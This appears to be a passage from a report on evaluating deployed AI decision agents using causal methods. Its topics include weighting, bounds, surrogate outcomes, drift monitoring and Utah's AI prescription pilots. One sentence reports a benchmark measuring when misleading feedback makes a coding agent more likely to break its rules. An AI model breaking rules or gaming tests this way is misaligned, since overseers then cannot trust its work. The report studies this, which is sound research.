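The evaluator can estimate the first effect directly from the randomisation, because they know the probability of each review. Estimating the other two requires a statistical model of how a review's effect depends on the run's history, because few recorded runs match a given policy from start to finish. If that model is wrong, the estimates may be too. All three estimates also assume that one run does not affect another.

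One experiment used τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers with their orders. Two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, acted as agents. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, reviewed their proposals and could approve them, replace them or suggest a question for the customer. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing look-ups and reviewing changes to records both raised the success rate. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing look-ups had almost no effect on average, but reviewing requests for account details helped, which a company would miss if it looked only at the average.

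Sawarni and colleagues checked their estimates of policy gain by testing nine review policies for GPT-5 nano in 456 new runs each. The estimates and the new runs both showed a gain for all nine policies, and the new result fell within the estimate's 95% confidence interval for eight of them. The estimates used 2,280 randomised runs that the researchers already had, while the check required more than 4,100 new ones. An evaluator can therefore compare many policies without trying each one, as the hospital did with the triage agent and its rival.

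In ToolSandbox, which simulates tasks on a phone, reviewing the tools for time and calculations raised GPT-5 nano's score by 1.8 points (confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing one of those tools, which converts dates into timestamps, raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But the experiment covered 49 overlapping groups of tools, and the intervals are not adjusted for the number of comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect, two or three groups would be expected to show a significant effect by chance. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming such findings in a separate trial with the comparisons fixed in advance. They also used a third benchmark, ImpossibleBench, to measure when misleading feedback makes a coding agent more likely to break its rules.

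The experiments were easy to randomise because nobody was harmed when a simulated order went wrong. Frontier models may make different mistakes from the small models tested, so the value of reviewing a particular tool may not carry over to them. The simulated runs were also separate, while a real shop's agents may compete for the last item in stock, so a review that saves one customer's order could cause another's to fail.

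## What can be recovered from records when nothing was randomised?

Many institutions first evaluate an agent after they have acted on its output for a year or more without a holdout. Evaluators can still estimate the agent's baseline accuracy or policy value from the institution's records, but they need three assumptions in place of randomisation.

The first is that the records include every confounder, meaning every common cause of the action and the outcome. If nurses give extra care to patients who look grey but don't record who looked grey, the patients who went without extra care will be healthier than their files suggest. An evaluator who relies on the files will then underestimate the danger the other patients would have faced without extra care.

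The second is overlap, meaning that similar cases sometimes receive each action. The third is that an action in one case does not affect the outcome of another. This fails on a ward with too few nurses, where extra care for one patient leaves less time for the others. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, add that the action must mean the same thing each time. "Extra care" in a hospital's records may cover anything from hourly checks to a single visit.

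In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) defend these assumptions for a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate a family. The data contain most of the information the workers use, and investigating one family probably doesn't affect another (unless the agency is short of investigators). To satisfy overlap, they suggest dropping calls where the decision was almost certain, which means the results don't apply to those calls. They accept that nobody can test the first assumption.

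### Fixed thresholds and decision logs

The triage hospital gives extra care to every patient with a predicted risk above 20% and to nobody else. To estimate the flagged patients' death rate under usual care, an evaluator needs some flagged patients who received it, and this rule leaves none, however many years of records the hospital keeps. Chen and colleagues point out that hospitals often reserve follow-up calls for patients above a fixed score, such as 10 on the LACE index, and that weighting methods then cannot be used.

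Overlap returns if staff sometimes depart from the rule, but the usefulness of those cases depends on why staff did so. A nurse who overrides a flag may have noticed that the patient is doing well, which makes that patient a poor comparison for flagged patients who received extra care. A patient who misses extra care because the ward is full is a better comparison, although a full ward may itself be more dangerous.

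A good decision log makes these problems visible. For each case, it should hold a copy of the inputs the agent received, the agent's version, forecast and recommended action, and the action staff took. The inputs must be copied at the time of the decision because hospital files keep changing. An evaluator who uses a later file may adjust for a blood test taken after extra care began, and so remove part of the care's effect from the estimate.

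If the agent chooses partly at random, the log should also include the probability it gave each action. The evaluator can then calculate the weights exactly instead of estimating them, at least where staff follow the agent. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues credit Swaminathan and Joachims with this argument in 2015, and add that the log must include the predictions if they can change outcomes. A logged probability of 0 or 1 is also useful because it shows which comparisons the records cannot support.

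### Weighting the patients who went without

Suppose the hospital's staff do not always follow the flag. Of the 200 flagged patients, 100 are severely ill and 100 moderately ill, and the files record each patient's severity. Staff give extra care to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the moderate ones. The rest get usual care.

| Flagged patients | Number | Got usual care | Deaths among these | Weight | Weighted deaths |
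|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Moderate | 100 | 80 | 8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 18 | | 60 |

Counting only the patients who got usual care gives a death rate of 18%, which is too low because most of them were moderate cases. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each patient's contribution by their chance of getting usual care. Severe cases had a 20% chance, so each one who got usual care counts five times, once for themselves and once for each of four similar patients who got extra care. The weighted total is 60 deaths in 200 patients, or 30%, which is the agent's true baseline precision.

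If the files did not record severity, the evaluator would know only that half of the flagged patients got usual care. Everyone would then have a weight of two, and the estimate would stay at 18%, with nothing in the calculation to reveal the error.

Weak overlap, by contrast, makes the estimate unstable. If staff gave extra care to 98 of the 100 severe cases, the other two would each have a weight of 50, and one death more or less among them would move the estimate by 25 percentage points.

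An evaluator can instead model the outcome. Under usual care, half of the severe patients and a tenth of the moderate ones died. Applying these rates to all 200 patients again gives 60 deaths. This method fails if the outcome model is wrong, just as weighting fails if the model of who gets which care is wrong. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two and need only one model to be right. They start with the outcome model's predictions and add its errors on the usual-care patients, multiplied by the weights.

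Suppose the outcome model wrongly puts the severe cases' risk at 40%, so it predicts 50 deaths in total. It predicts eight deaths among the 20 severe cases under usual care, but ten occurred. The two deaths it missed have a weight of five each, so correcting for them adds ten and brings the total back to 60. If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the model's errors average out to zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the total. Neither the outcome model nor the weights can correct for a confounder that nobody recorded.

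### Scoring prediction models against outcomes that did not happen

The same weights can correct other measures, such as recall, the AUC and squared error. Using the Allegheny data on more than 30,000 calls, Coston and colleagues compared two models that predict whether the hotline will receive another call about the same family within six months. They trained one model on all the calls and the other only on calls that were not followed by an investigation.

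The usual evaluation, which compares predictions with observed outcomes, scored the first model higher. An evaluation on uninvestigated calls alone scored the two about equally. The doubly robust evaluation scored the second model higher on both discrimination and calibration, and showed that the first underestimated the risk of not investigating a family. The first model predicted low risk for certain families because they rarely came back to the agency's attention, but it did not account for the investigations that had caused this. Coston and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew every potential outcome, and the usual evaluation again ranked the wrong model higher.

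Boyer and colleagues prove that such corrections are valid even for a badly built prediction model, as long as the evaluator's supporting models are correct. In one of their simulations, ordinary scoring gave a squared error of 2.9 for a model trained on everyone and 5.5 for a model trained for untreated patients, but their true errors without treatment were 3.6 and 1.0. Weighting recovered both true errors.

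Boyer and colleagues also scored two models of heart attack and stroke risk among 4,149 Americans to estimate how well each would predict if nobody took statins. One, a standard model, had a squared error of 0.069 on the outcomes that occurred. The corrected error was 0.086 with an outcome model, 0.109 with weighting and 0.090 with the doubly robust method. All three should agree apart from chance if the supporting models are right, so Boyer and colleagues suspect that at least one is wrong. The AUC, which measures ranking, rose from 0.71 to between 0.72 and 0.75 after correction, according to the paper's table, although its text describes a fall. Removing the effect of treatment can therefore improve a model's measured ranking while worsening its measured overall error.

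Treatment often starts some time after the prediction, which can also bias the evaluation. Suppose an evaluator tests forecasts of survival without a transplant on the people who never received one. Someone who died in the first month had little chance to receive an organ, so early deaths are overrepresented in this group and make life without a transplant look more dangerous than it is.

*Prediction under interventions* (Keogh and van Geloven, 2023) avoids this by following each patient until treatment starts and then dropping them from the calculation. Patients who remain untreated get a larger weight to stand in for similar patients who were dropped. In simulations that deliberately broke one of the assumptions, the method was still less biased than the simple comparison in 58 of 64 cases.

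They applied it to 43,190 people on the American waiting list for a liver. The outcome was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one, both close to the corrected outcome rates. But the model ranked patients' risk without a transplant much better than their risk with one. Its concordance index, a version of the AUC for survival times, was 0.749 without a transplant and 0.561 with one. A surgeon could use the model to see who is in danger on the list, but it is little help in predicting who will do well with a new liver.

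### Correcting the triage agent's score

When every flagged patient gets extra care, weighting is impossible. Ansari and colleagues get round this by bringing in an estimate of the treatment's effect from elsewhere. Their formulas need the observed precision, the share of patients flagged, the death rate among the unflagged and the agent's effect on overall mortality:

Corrected precision = observed precision − (effect on mortality ÷ share flagged)

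Corrected recall = 1 − (deaths among the unflagged ÷ deaths without the agent)

The second formula expresses both kinds of deaths as shares of all patients. The triage agent flags 20% of patients, of whom 15% die, and overall mortality with the agent is 4.6%. If the agent's effect is −3 percentage points, mortality without it would be 7.6%. Corrected precision is then 15% + 3%/0.2 = 30%. Deaths among the unflagged are 1.6% of all patients, so corrected recall is 1 − 1.6/7.6, or 79%, and both corrected figures match the agent's true baseline figures.

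The −3 points come from outside. Extra care lowers a flagged patient's risk by 15 points, and 20% of all patients receive it because of the agent, which makes 3 points overall. If some patients already received the treatment before deployment, the evaluator must subtract its effect on them. An evaluator who instead believes that extra care lowers the risk by only 7.5 points will get quite different answers from the same hospital records:

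| Assumed effect of extra care | Effect on mortality | Corrected precision | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 65% |
| −7.5 points | −1.5 points | 22.5% | 74% |
| −15 points | −3 points | 30% | 79% |
| −22.5 points | −4.5 points | 37.5% | 82% |

Each point of error in the assumed effect changes the corrected precision by one point, because every flag leads to extra care that the patient would not otherwise have had. If only a third of flags did, the corrected precision would change by a third of a point. Ansari and colleagues conclude that confounding hardly matters where the number of treatments is fixed, as in an intensive care unit that is always full. Their conclusion holds only if the error in the estimated effect is the same before and after deployment, which is doubtful when the agent has changed which patients get beds.

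The correction also cannot show whether the agent saves lives, because the number of lives saved is an input to the formula. If there is already reliable evidence about the treatment's effect, ideally from a trial, the correction is useful for checking whether the forecasts are still good. Without such evidence, the evaluator must estimate the effect from patient records and again assume that they include every confounder.

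Instead of the outside estimate, a hospital could use its death rate from before deployment, 7.6%, as the rate without the agent. This gives the same answer if nothing else has changed, but Ansari and colleagues think hospitals change too much for that assumption to hold. Their formulas cover agents that make one yes-or-no forecast per patient and influence care only through alerts. If doctors can also see unflagged patients' scores, the formulas may fail.

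### Learning from logged predictions

Before deploying a new pricing agent, a lender may want to know how it would change default rates. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study an obvious approach, which is to train a second model to predict defaults from the borrower's features and the old agent's prediction. The evaluator can then feed in the new agent's predictions and see what default rates the second model predicts.

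This usually fails if the old agent followed a fixed rule, as in the earlier lending examples. Suppose a borrower's debt burden x runs from 0 to 1, the agent predicts a default risk of 0.5x, and the records show a default rate of exactly 0.5x. Debt alone may cause the defaults, or the default rate may be 0.2x plus 0.6 times the prediction, because a higher prediction leads to a higher interest rate. Both explanations fit the records exactly. For a borrower with a debt burden of 0.4, the prediction and the default rate are both 20%. If a new agent halves the prediction to 10%, the default rate stays at 20% under the first explanation and falls to 14% under the second.

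Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions that can make the method work. One is random noise in the old predictions, which some systems add to protect privacy. Borrowers with the same debt then receive different predictions, and the evaluator can compare their default rates to estimate the effect of the prediction. The evaluator can learn only about predictions that the old agent sometimes made for such borrowers, so if the noise is small, the evaluator can assess only small changes to the predictions.

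Another is that the agent's predictions follow a more complicated pattern than the features' direct effect. If the agent predicts 0.5x² from debt x, and debt itself raises default in a straight line, any curve in the default rates must come from the predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect this to be common with large modern models. It is hard to rely on, though, because the evaluator must assume that debt's direct effect is not curved and cannot confirm this from the records.

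The last condition is that the agent sorts people into a few classes, so its output jumps at a threshold while people's features change smoothly. A jump in outcomes at the threshold must then be due to the classification. To apply the result to people far from the threshold, the evaluator must also assume that the classification affects everyone equally.

In experiments with American census data and simulated effects, adding the old prediction as an input made forecasts under a new agent worse when none of the conditions held. Meeting any one of them prevented this. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend updating the agent in small steps, because the conclusions become more fragile the further the new agent departs from the old one.

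### Monitoring an agent in use

A hospital also needs to notice when an agent's forecasts get worse. The simplest way is to compare forecasts with outcomes among patients who received usual care, but these patients mostly have low predicted risk. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that this does not bias the comparison if the hospital makes it among patients with the same forecast.

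If staff choose whom to treat by the forecast alone, about 30% of the patients with a 30% forecast risk of death who are left with usual care should die, however few they are. A rise to 40% means the forecast has gone out of date. The method also works if staff use information that is not in the records, provided the resulting bias stays constant. If they always choose the sicker patients for treatment, the death rate among the others might be 25%, but a rise to 35% would still be a warning. The method adds up the gaps between forecasts and outcomes as patients arrive, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit set to keep false alarms rare.

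Feng and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using records from 2,434 patients in San Francisco. The method raised an alarm in late 2020, when the pandemic had changed who was having operations and anaesthetists had changed how they gave anti-nausea drugs. It raised no alarm when the researchers kept retraining the model.

Ansari and colleagues object that detection weakens as clinicians trust the model more, which is also when ordinary scores are most distorted. Feng and colleagues' own simulations support this. Greater trust generally delayed the alarm, and a rival method based on weighting never detected the problem at the highest level of trust, even with the exact weights. Detection weakens because high trust leaves few flagged patients untreated, a problem known as lack of overlap. If staff act on 95% of 200 flags a year instead of half, the hospital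 has ten untreated patients to learn from instead of 100. Trust did not slow detection in every simulation, and it should matter less when the forecasts go wrong for patients whom staff rarely treat.

Ansari and colleagues also object that the procedure raises an alarm without measuring how far performance has fallen. Their own correction measures the fall and doesn't require untreated flagged patients, but it can give a wrong result where Feng and colleagues' method would not. Suppose extra care becomes half as effective, so 22.5% of flagged patients die instead of 15%. A hospital that still assumes extra care lowers the death rate by 15 percentage points will calculate a precision of 37.5% and wrongly conclude that the agent has improved.

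*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, a second paper by Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), compared six procedures for monitoring a model that predicts hospital readmission. Half used ordinary records and half used randomised treatment. Tracking average precision is easy to explain but slow, and with ordinary records it requires overlap and a preliminary period for learning how staff respond to the model. Checking whether the forecasts are too extreme in any subgroup was consistently the fastest of the methods that adjusted for treatment. This check doesn't need overlap to keep false alarms rare, though it can't detect errors about a treatment that nobody in the subgroup receives.

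Randomisation sped up detection when the forecasts went wrong for the less common treatment, because it gave that treatment to more patients, but slowed it down when they went wrong for the more common one, because fewer patients then received it.

### Thresholds, other hospitals and expert judgement

A fixed threshold leaves no overlap, but an evaluator can still compare patients just above and just below it, as in the funding-line studies of grant applicants. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. If 20% of patients just below the threshold die, compared with 10% of those just above it, who receive extra care, then that care roughly halves the risk of death for patients near the threshold.

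The comparison assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold. It fails if doctors re-enter a test result to push a patient they are worried about over the threshold, or if the same score also triggers a visit from a specialist. It also shows the effect only for patients near the threshold. It would not work for the triage agent in the running example, because the agent's only forecasts are 30% and 2%, and no patient is near the 20% threshold.

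An evaluator can find the missing patients at a site with different practices. Suppose a second hospital doesn't use the triage agent but lets an evaluator run it on stored records. If 30% of the patients the agent would have flagged died, that figure estimates the agent's baseline precision. The cardiac-arrest study of Korean and Italian patients used the same reasoning. The evaluator has to assume that patients with the same recorded features are alike at both hospitals, and that the hospitals differ only in the care under study.

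Comparing the unflagged patients at the two hospitals provides a partial check. Their death rate is 2% at the first hospital, so a rate of 4% at the second would suggest sicker patients or worse care in general. A rate of 2% would be reassuring, but the hospitals could still differ in how they treat their sickest patients.

Clinicians within one hospital also differ in how often they follow alerts. If the rota assigns patients to clinicians effectively by chance, an evaluator can compare the patients of clinicians who follow alerts more often with the patients of those who follow them less. Statisticians call the rota an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing the action. But clinicians who follow alerts may also be more careful in general, and the evaluator would then mistake the effects of that care for effects of the alerts. Feng and colleagues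 mention instrumental variables as an option for future monitoring but did not test them.

Where no comparison group exists, experts can judge what would have happened, as the panel in the cardiac-arrest study did. Coston and colleagues similarly used social workers' decisions to check their two models. If the workers are good at assessing risk, the children they removed from home should have had the highest predicted risk, and the calls they never investigated the lowest. The predictions of the model trained only on uninvestigated calls followed this pattern. Under the model trained on all calls, the uninvestigated group contained more high-risk cases than any other group.

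If each model had selected half of all calls for investigation, roughly the agency's actual rate, the first would have included 73% of the cases that ended in removal and the second only slightly more than half. This supports the doubly robust evaluation, but the check assumes that the social workers were right, so a model that shared their prejudices would also have passed it.

### Bounds

When none of these assumptions is credible, the evaluator can calculate the range of answers consistent with the records and see how much each added assumption narrows it. Suppose again that all 200 flagged patients get extra care and 30 of them die, while 16 of the other 800 die. Under usual care, anywhere from 0 to 200 of the flagged patients could have died.

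| Assumption about extra care | Precision | Recall | Lives saved per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 0–93% | −30 to 170 |
| It never kills anyone | 15–100% | 65–93% | 0 to 170 |
| It never kills anyone and prevents at most half of deaths | 15–30% | 65–79% | 0 to 30 |

All three rows also assume that the agent does not affect the unflagged patients. Without any assumption about extra care, the hospital can't tell whether the agent helps or harms. The last row is much more informative, and a doctor may find it easier to defend an upper limit on a treatment's effect than an exact figure.

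A few departures from the rule narrow the range considerably. In the weighting example, 100 of the 200 flagged patients received usual care and 18 of them died. If nothing is known about the other 100, the baseline precision is between 9% and 59%. The width of this range, 50 percentage points, equals the share of flagged patients who got extra care.

An evaluator can also relax the assumption about confounders without dropping it. Suppose the patients who got extra care could have been anywhere from two-thirds to one and a half times as likely to die under usual care as their files suggest. The precision, which weighting put at 30%, could then be anywhere from 23% to 40.5%. A hospital that requires a precision of at least 20% can keep the agent on this evidence, but one that requires 30% would need better evidence, such as a small holdout.

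## What does a long wait for the outcome add?

Every method covered so far needs outcomes, and some outcomes take years. The agent usually keeps working in the meantime. If it decides r cases a month and each outcome takes T months, it will have made rT + n decisions by the time the outcomes of the first n cases are known.

| Agent and outcome | Cases decided | Wait | Decisions made before the first 1,000 results are complete |
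|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, death within a month | 1,000 a month | 1 month | 2,000 |
| Triage, death within a year | 1,000 a month | 12 months | 13,000 |
| Lending, default within two years | 5,000 a month | 24 months | 121,000 |
| Research funding, results after five years | 1,000 a year | 5 years | 6,000 |

Suppose a hospital has unknowingly deployed the mirror agent, which causes 60 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. If the hospital counts deaths within a month and switches the agent off as soon as it has the first 1,000 results, the agent's decisions will have caused 120 extra deaths. The total rises to 780 if the hospital counts deaths within a year.

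Counting only the outcomes so far can make a new agent look better than it is. Suppose 10% of a lender's borrowers default within two years, at an even pace. If a new agent has approved the same number of loans each month for a year, its average loan is six months old, and only 2.5% of its borrowers have defaulted. The old agent's loans have all run for two years, and 10% of its borrowers have defaulted. The two agents may be equally good, so the evaluator should compare their loans at the same age.

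A long wait also gives other decisions time to shape the outcome. A lending agent may approve a loan in January and raise the borrower's credit limit in June, and a collections team may offer relief in October. If the borrower defaults the next year, all three decisions may have contributed. A randomised comparison still gives a valid estimate of the January decision's effect, but only in combination with what the agent and the staff usually did afterwards. If the collections team changes its policy, the estimate may no longer apply. The effect can also change direction over time. This seems to have happened in the Mexican credit-card experiment, where a higher minimum payment raised default at first and lowered it years later.

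Meanwhile, the comparison group goes out of date. Before deployment, 76 of every 1,000 patients at the triage hospital died. Suppose that during a two-year wait, a new drug cuts the flagged patients' risk of death under usual care from 30% to 22%, and extra care still halves whatever risk remains. With the agent, 38 of every 1,000 patients die. An evaluator who compares this with the old 76 will credit the agent with saving 38 lives, but 16 of those are due to the drug. A holdout that runs throughout the wait avoids this mistake, but its results describe usual care during that period, which may differ from usual care when the hospital reads them.

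### Results for a version that is no longer in use

Developers often replace an agent long before its results arrive. If a hospital updates its agent every three months and judges it by deaths within a year, version 5 is in use when the first results for version 1 come in. A new trial for each update would have the same problem.

Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, show how an evaluator can use a trial of old versions to calculate a range for the new version's policy value. They allow the outcome to depend on the patient, the model's output and the model's performance, which they treat as a single number such as precision. Performance matters because staff take alerts less seriously from a model that raises many false alarms. The method relies on three further assumptions:

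- For a given output, better performance never makes a patient's outcome worse.
- One output is neutral, meaning that the model's performance makes no difference to patients who receive it. In an alert system the neutral output is silence, so patients without an alert fare as they would if there were no model.
- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum, such as death and survival.

Suppose a trial compared wards that used version 1 of a sepsis alert with control wards without one. Version 2 has the same precision as version 1 and flags the same number of patients, but not all the same ones. The figures in the table are per 1,000 patients and leave out random variation.

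| Patients | Number | Deaths recorded in the trial | Possible deaths with version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both versions | 150 | 25 with version 1 | 25 |
| Flagged only by version 1 | 50 | 10 in the control wards | 10 |
| Flagged only by version 2 | 50 | 10, without any alert | 0–50 |
| Flagged by neither | 750 | 6, without any alert | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 41–91 |

The first row is exact because the two versions give these patients the same output and staff trust them equally. If version 2 were more precise, the evaluator could conclude only that at most 25 of these patients would die. The second and fourth rows rely on the assumption that silence is neutral. The trial gives no information about what an alert would do for the patients in the third row, because nobody raised one for them.

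The trial recorded 46 deaths per 1,000 patients with version 1 and 76 in the control wards. The range for version 2, 41 to 91, includes both figures, so it cannot show whether version 2 is better than version 1 or better than no agent. Chen and Oberst accept that their bounds are pessimistic and suggest that an evaluator might sometimes assume that alerts do no harm. Under that assumption, at most ten of the 50 newly flagged patients would die, and the total would be at most 51. Version 2 would then be better than no agent, but it might still be slightly worse than version 1.

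The same reasoning applies when a hospital changes the threshold. If it raises the threshold, some patients lose their alerts, and the control wards show how similar patients fare without alerts. If it lowers the threshold, some patients get alerts that no similar patients have received before, so the trial provides no evidence of the effect.

Two of these assumptions can be partly tested, unlike the assumption that records include every confounder. If a trial includes two models with different performance, the evaluator can compare outcomes among patients for whom both gave the same output. Worse outcomes under the better model would refute the first assumption. To test the second, the evaluator can compare patients who got no alert under either model, or under a model and in the control group. Getting no alert would probably not be neutral on a ward with too few nurses, for example.

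Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several models in one trial, and illustrate the benefit with a simulation of 5,000 patients. The patients belong to four equally common groups, whose risk of a disease ranges from 50% to 90%. An alert does little for the group at highest risk, because doctors are already watching those patients, but it raises survival by at least 50 percentage points in the other three. One of the trial's two models alerts doctors to one of these three groups, and the other alerts them to the remaining two.

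Neither of the two new models was in the trial. The first alerts doctors to the two groups at highest risk. It predicts the disease correctly in 62.5% of cases, and 48% of patients survive. The second alerts doctors to the three groups that benefit. It predicts correctly in 47.5% of cases, and 71% of patients survive. An evaluator who chose by accuracy would therefore have deployed the first model, under which fewer patients survive. The trial had covered every alert that the second model would raise, so the bounds on its survival rate were narrow, and even the lower bound was above the survival rate of every policy in the trial.

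### Using the correct answer to narrow the range

*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, July 2026) extends this method to cases where the correct answer eventually becomes known, such as a diagnosis that doctors confirm later. Its main new assumption, counterfactual correctness, is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome for a patient than a wrong one would have. This assumption could fail if doctors tend to do the opposite of a model's recommendations.

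Zhang and colleagues also weaken the assumption about performance. They assume only that better performance never makes a correct alert less helpful or a wrong one less harmful. Better performance may make a wrong alert more harmful, because staff follow a trusted model more closely even when it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues measure performance separately for each type of patient, because staff learn where a model is reliable.

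In the sepsis example, suppose later tests show that 30 of the 50 newly flagged patients had sepsis, and that eight of these 30 and two of the other 20 died without an alert. An alert is correct for the 30, so at most eight of them would die with it. It is wrong for the other 20, so at least two and possibly all of them would die with it. The range for the 50 patients narrows from 0–50 deaths to 2–28. If the two versions are also equally precise for each type of patient they both flag, the total for version 2 is between 43 and 69. The hospital can then conclude that version 2 is better than no agent, without assuming that false alarms are harmless.

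This works because an alert doesn't change whether the patient had sepsis. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that predictions don't influence the correct answer, so their method suits diagnosis better than forecasts of events that the agent helps to prevent or cause. The triage agent forecasts who would die under usual care, which can't be observed for patients who receive extra care. The trial did record the answer for newly flagged patients, but even for them, assuming that a correct alert can't make the outcome worse doesn't narrow the range of possible deaths. If ten of the 50 died without an alert, a correct alert can't do worse for those ten, but a wrong alert could still lead to the death of any of the other 40, so the range stays at 0 to 50.

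Zhang and colleagues tested the method with data on 1,891 American defendants from an earlier experiment in which some judges saw risk scores before setting bail. They simulated the judges' decisions and the defendants' behaviour. Each outcome was scored from 0 to 1, with a higher score if the defendant appeared in court and a slightly lower one if the judge set bail. The correct answer was whether the defendant would have failed to appear if released without bail. The table shows the width of the range for each new alert system.

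| Data available | New system alerts on | Width, 2025 method | Width, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of a stricter threshold | 80% of defendants | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Trial of a different risk score | 46% | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Records from before any alerts | 28% | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Records from before any alerts | 80% | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Same records, correct answer missing after bail | 28% | 0.28 | 0.20 |

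The new method's ranges all contained the true value, even in the last test, where the missing answers violated its assumptions. But the true values in the five tests all lay between 0.695 and 0.728, and even the narrowest range would be too wide to choose between two systems that close. The method is more useful for ruling out bad updates than for picking the best one.

Both methods also assume that the patients, the staff and usual care haven't changed since the trial. If the new drug had arrived since then, the ranges could be wrong no matter how carefully the evaluator calculated them.

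### Early substitutes for the final outcome

Evaluators can shorten the wait by using a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for the final outcome. A hospital might use blood pressure after a day instead of survival after a year, and a lender might use missed payments in the first three months instead of default within two years.

Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one. The evaluator first uses older records, which contain both early and final outcomes, to predict the final outcome from the early measures. This prediction is the surrogate index. The evaluator then calculates the index for the new cases and compares its average between those that received the action and those that did not. In symbols, if S stands for the early measures, Y for the final outcome and h(S) for the average of Y among older cases with the same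 S, the estimated effect is

E[h(S) | action] − E[h(S) | no action].

This equals the true effect on the final outcome if three conditions hold. The two groups of new cases must be comparable, which randomisation can ensure. The early measures must predict the final outcome in the same way in the old and new cases. Most importantly, the action must affect the final outcome only through the early measures, so that once the evaluator knows S, also knowing the action doesn't improve the prediction of Y.

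Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California that had assigned participants at random. They could have used employment in the first year and a half to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with smaller standard errors than if they had waited. Job training plausibly meets the central condition because much of its later benefit comes from getting people into work early, but a decision agent may not meet it.

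Suppose a lender's older records show that 40% of borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months later default, compared with 5% of the others. On standard terms, 20% of borrowers miss an early payment, and 12% eventually default. A new agent offers borrowers smaller payments for the first three months, and the share who miss one falls to 5%. The index then predicts that the default rate will fall by almost half, to 40% × 0.05 + 5% × 0.95, or about 6.8%. But full payments resume in the fourth month, the same people struggle to pay, and 12% default as before.

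An early missed payment used to be a sign that a borrower was short of money. The agent reduced early missed payments without relieving the shortage. If 40% of those who still miss an early payment default, the default rate among borrowers who don't miss one must have risen from 5% to about 10.5%. An evaluator can detect this by checking whether borrowers with the same early record default equally often with and without the agent, but only once some final outcomes are in, when much of the wait is over.

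An early measure can also miss harm. A higher credit limit may give borrowers the cash to make their first few payments but leave them with more debt later. Adding measures such as the borrower's total debt and bank balance would help in both examples, because they capture more of the ways the agent's decision could affect default. The evaluator still has to know what those ways are, and a new kind of decision may affect default in a way that nobody measured in the older records.

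### Reviewing the decision when it is made

Expert reviewers can also judge a decision before its outcome exists, by looking at the information the agent had and deciding whether its action was reasonable. The outcome can't distort their judgement, as it could for the panel of cardiac-arrest experts, who knew that their patients had died. The result is available within hours and applies to the version of the agent in use. But it measures how often the agent agrees with the reviewers, which may or may not mean that patients are better off.

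Utah is using this kind of review to supervise an AI system from Nolla Health that is allowed to write initial acne prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician then reviews them daily. In the third, physicians review a sample each week. The system can prescribe only topical treatments, to adults without severe acne, and the pilot ends in October 2027.

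Acne treatments usually take about 12 weeks to show their full effect. If the system took on 50 new patients a week, it would have treated 600 by the time the first patients' results were clear, and could already have reached the third stage. Most decisions about how much supervision to remove must therefore rely only on review at decision time.

The state's own account describes stricter review in the first stage but less frequent review later. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. A pilot can advance only if physicians agree with the AI system in at least 95% of cases, over hundreds of cases, and the system never misses a "hard stop", a rule that excludes patients such as pregnant women. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly, and later audit at least 10% of them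 each month.

Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier use. A rate of 96% on 100 patients has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the state is right to require more than 100 cases. The rule about hard stops is weaker than it sounds, because if 30 of 300 patients should trigger one, the system could catch all 30 and still have a true miss rate of almost 10%.

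How physicians carry out the review also affects the agreement rate. A physician who sees the AI system's choice first may approve a prescription that they would not have written themselves. If they write their own prescription first, agreement will probably be lower but will be more informative. Who employs the physicians also matters. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system's recommendations generally matched physicians' judgement in the first five months, but that the physicians were Doctronic's own and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

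Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment of things like side effects and whether the drug still works, according to TechTarget. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), inviting the board to evaluate the system by how often it agreed with physicians and how often it referred cases to them. Neither figure shows whether patients do better than they would with ordinary renewals. The state also collects reports of serious harm from its pilots, but without a comparison group it cannot tell how many of those patients would have been harmed anyway.

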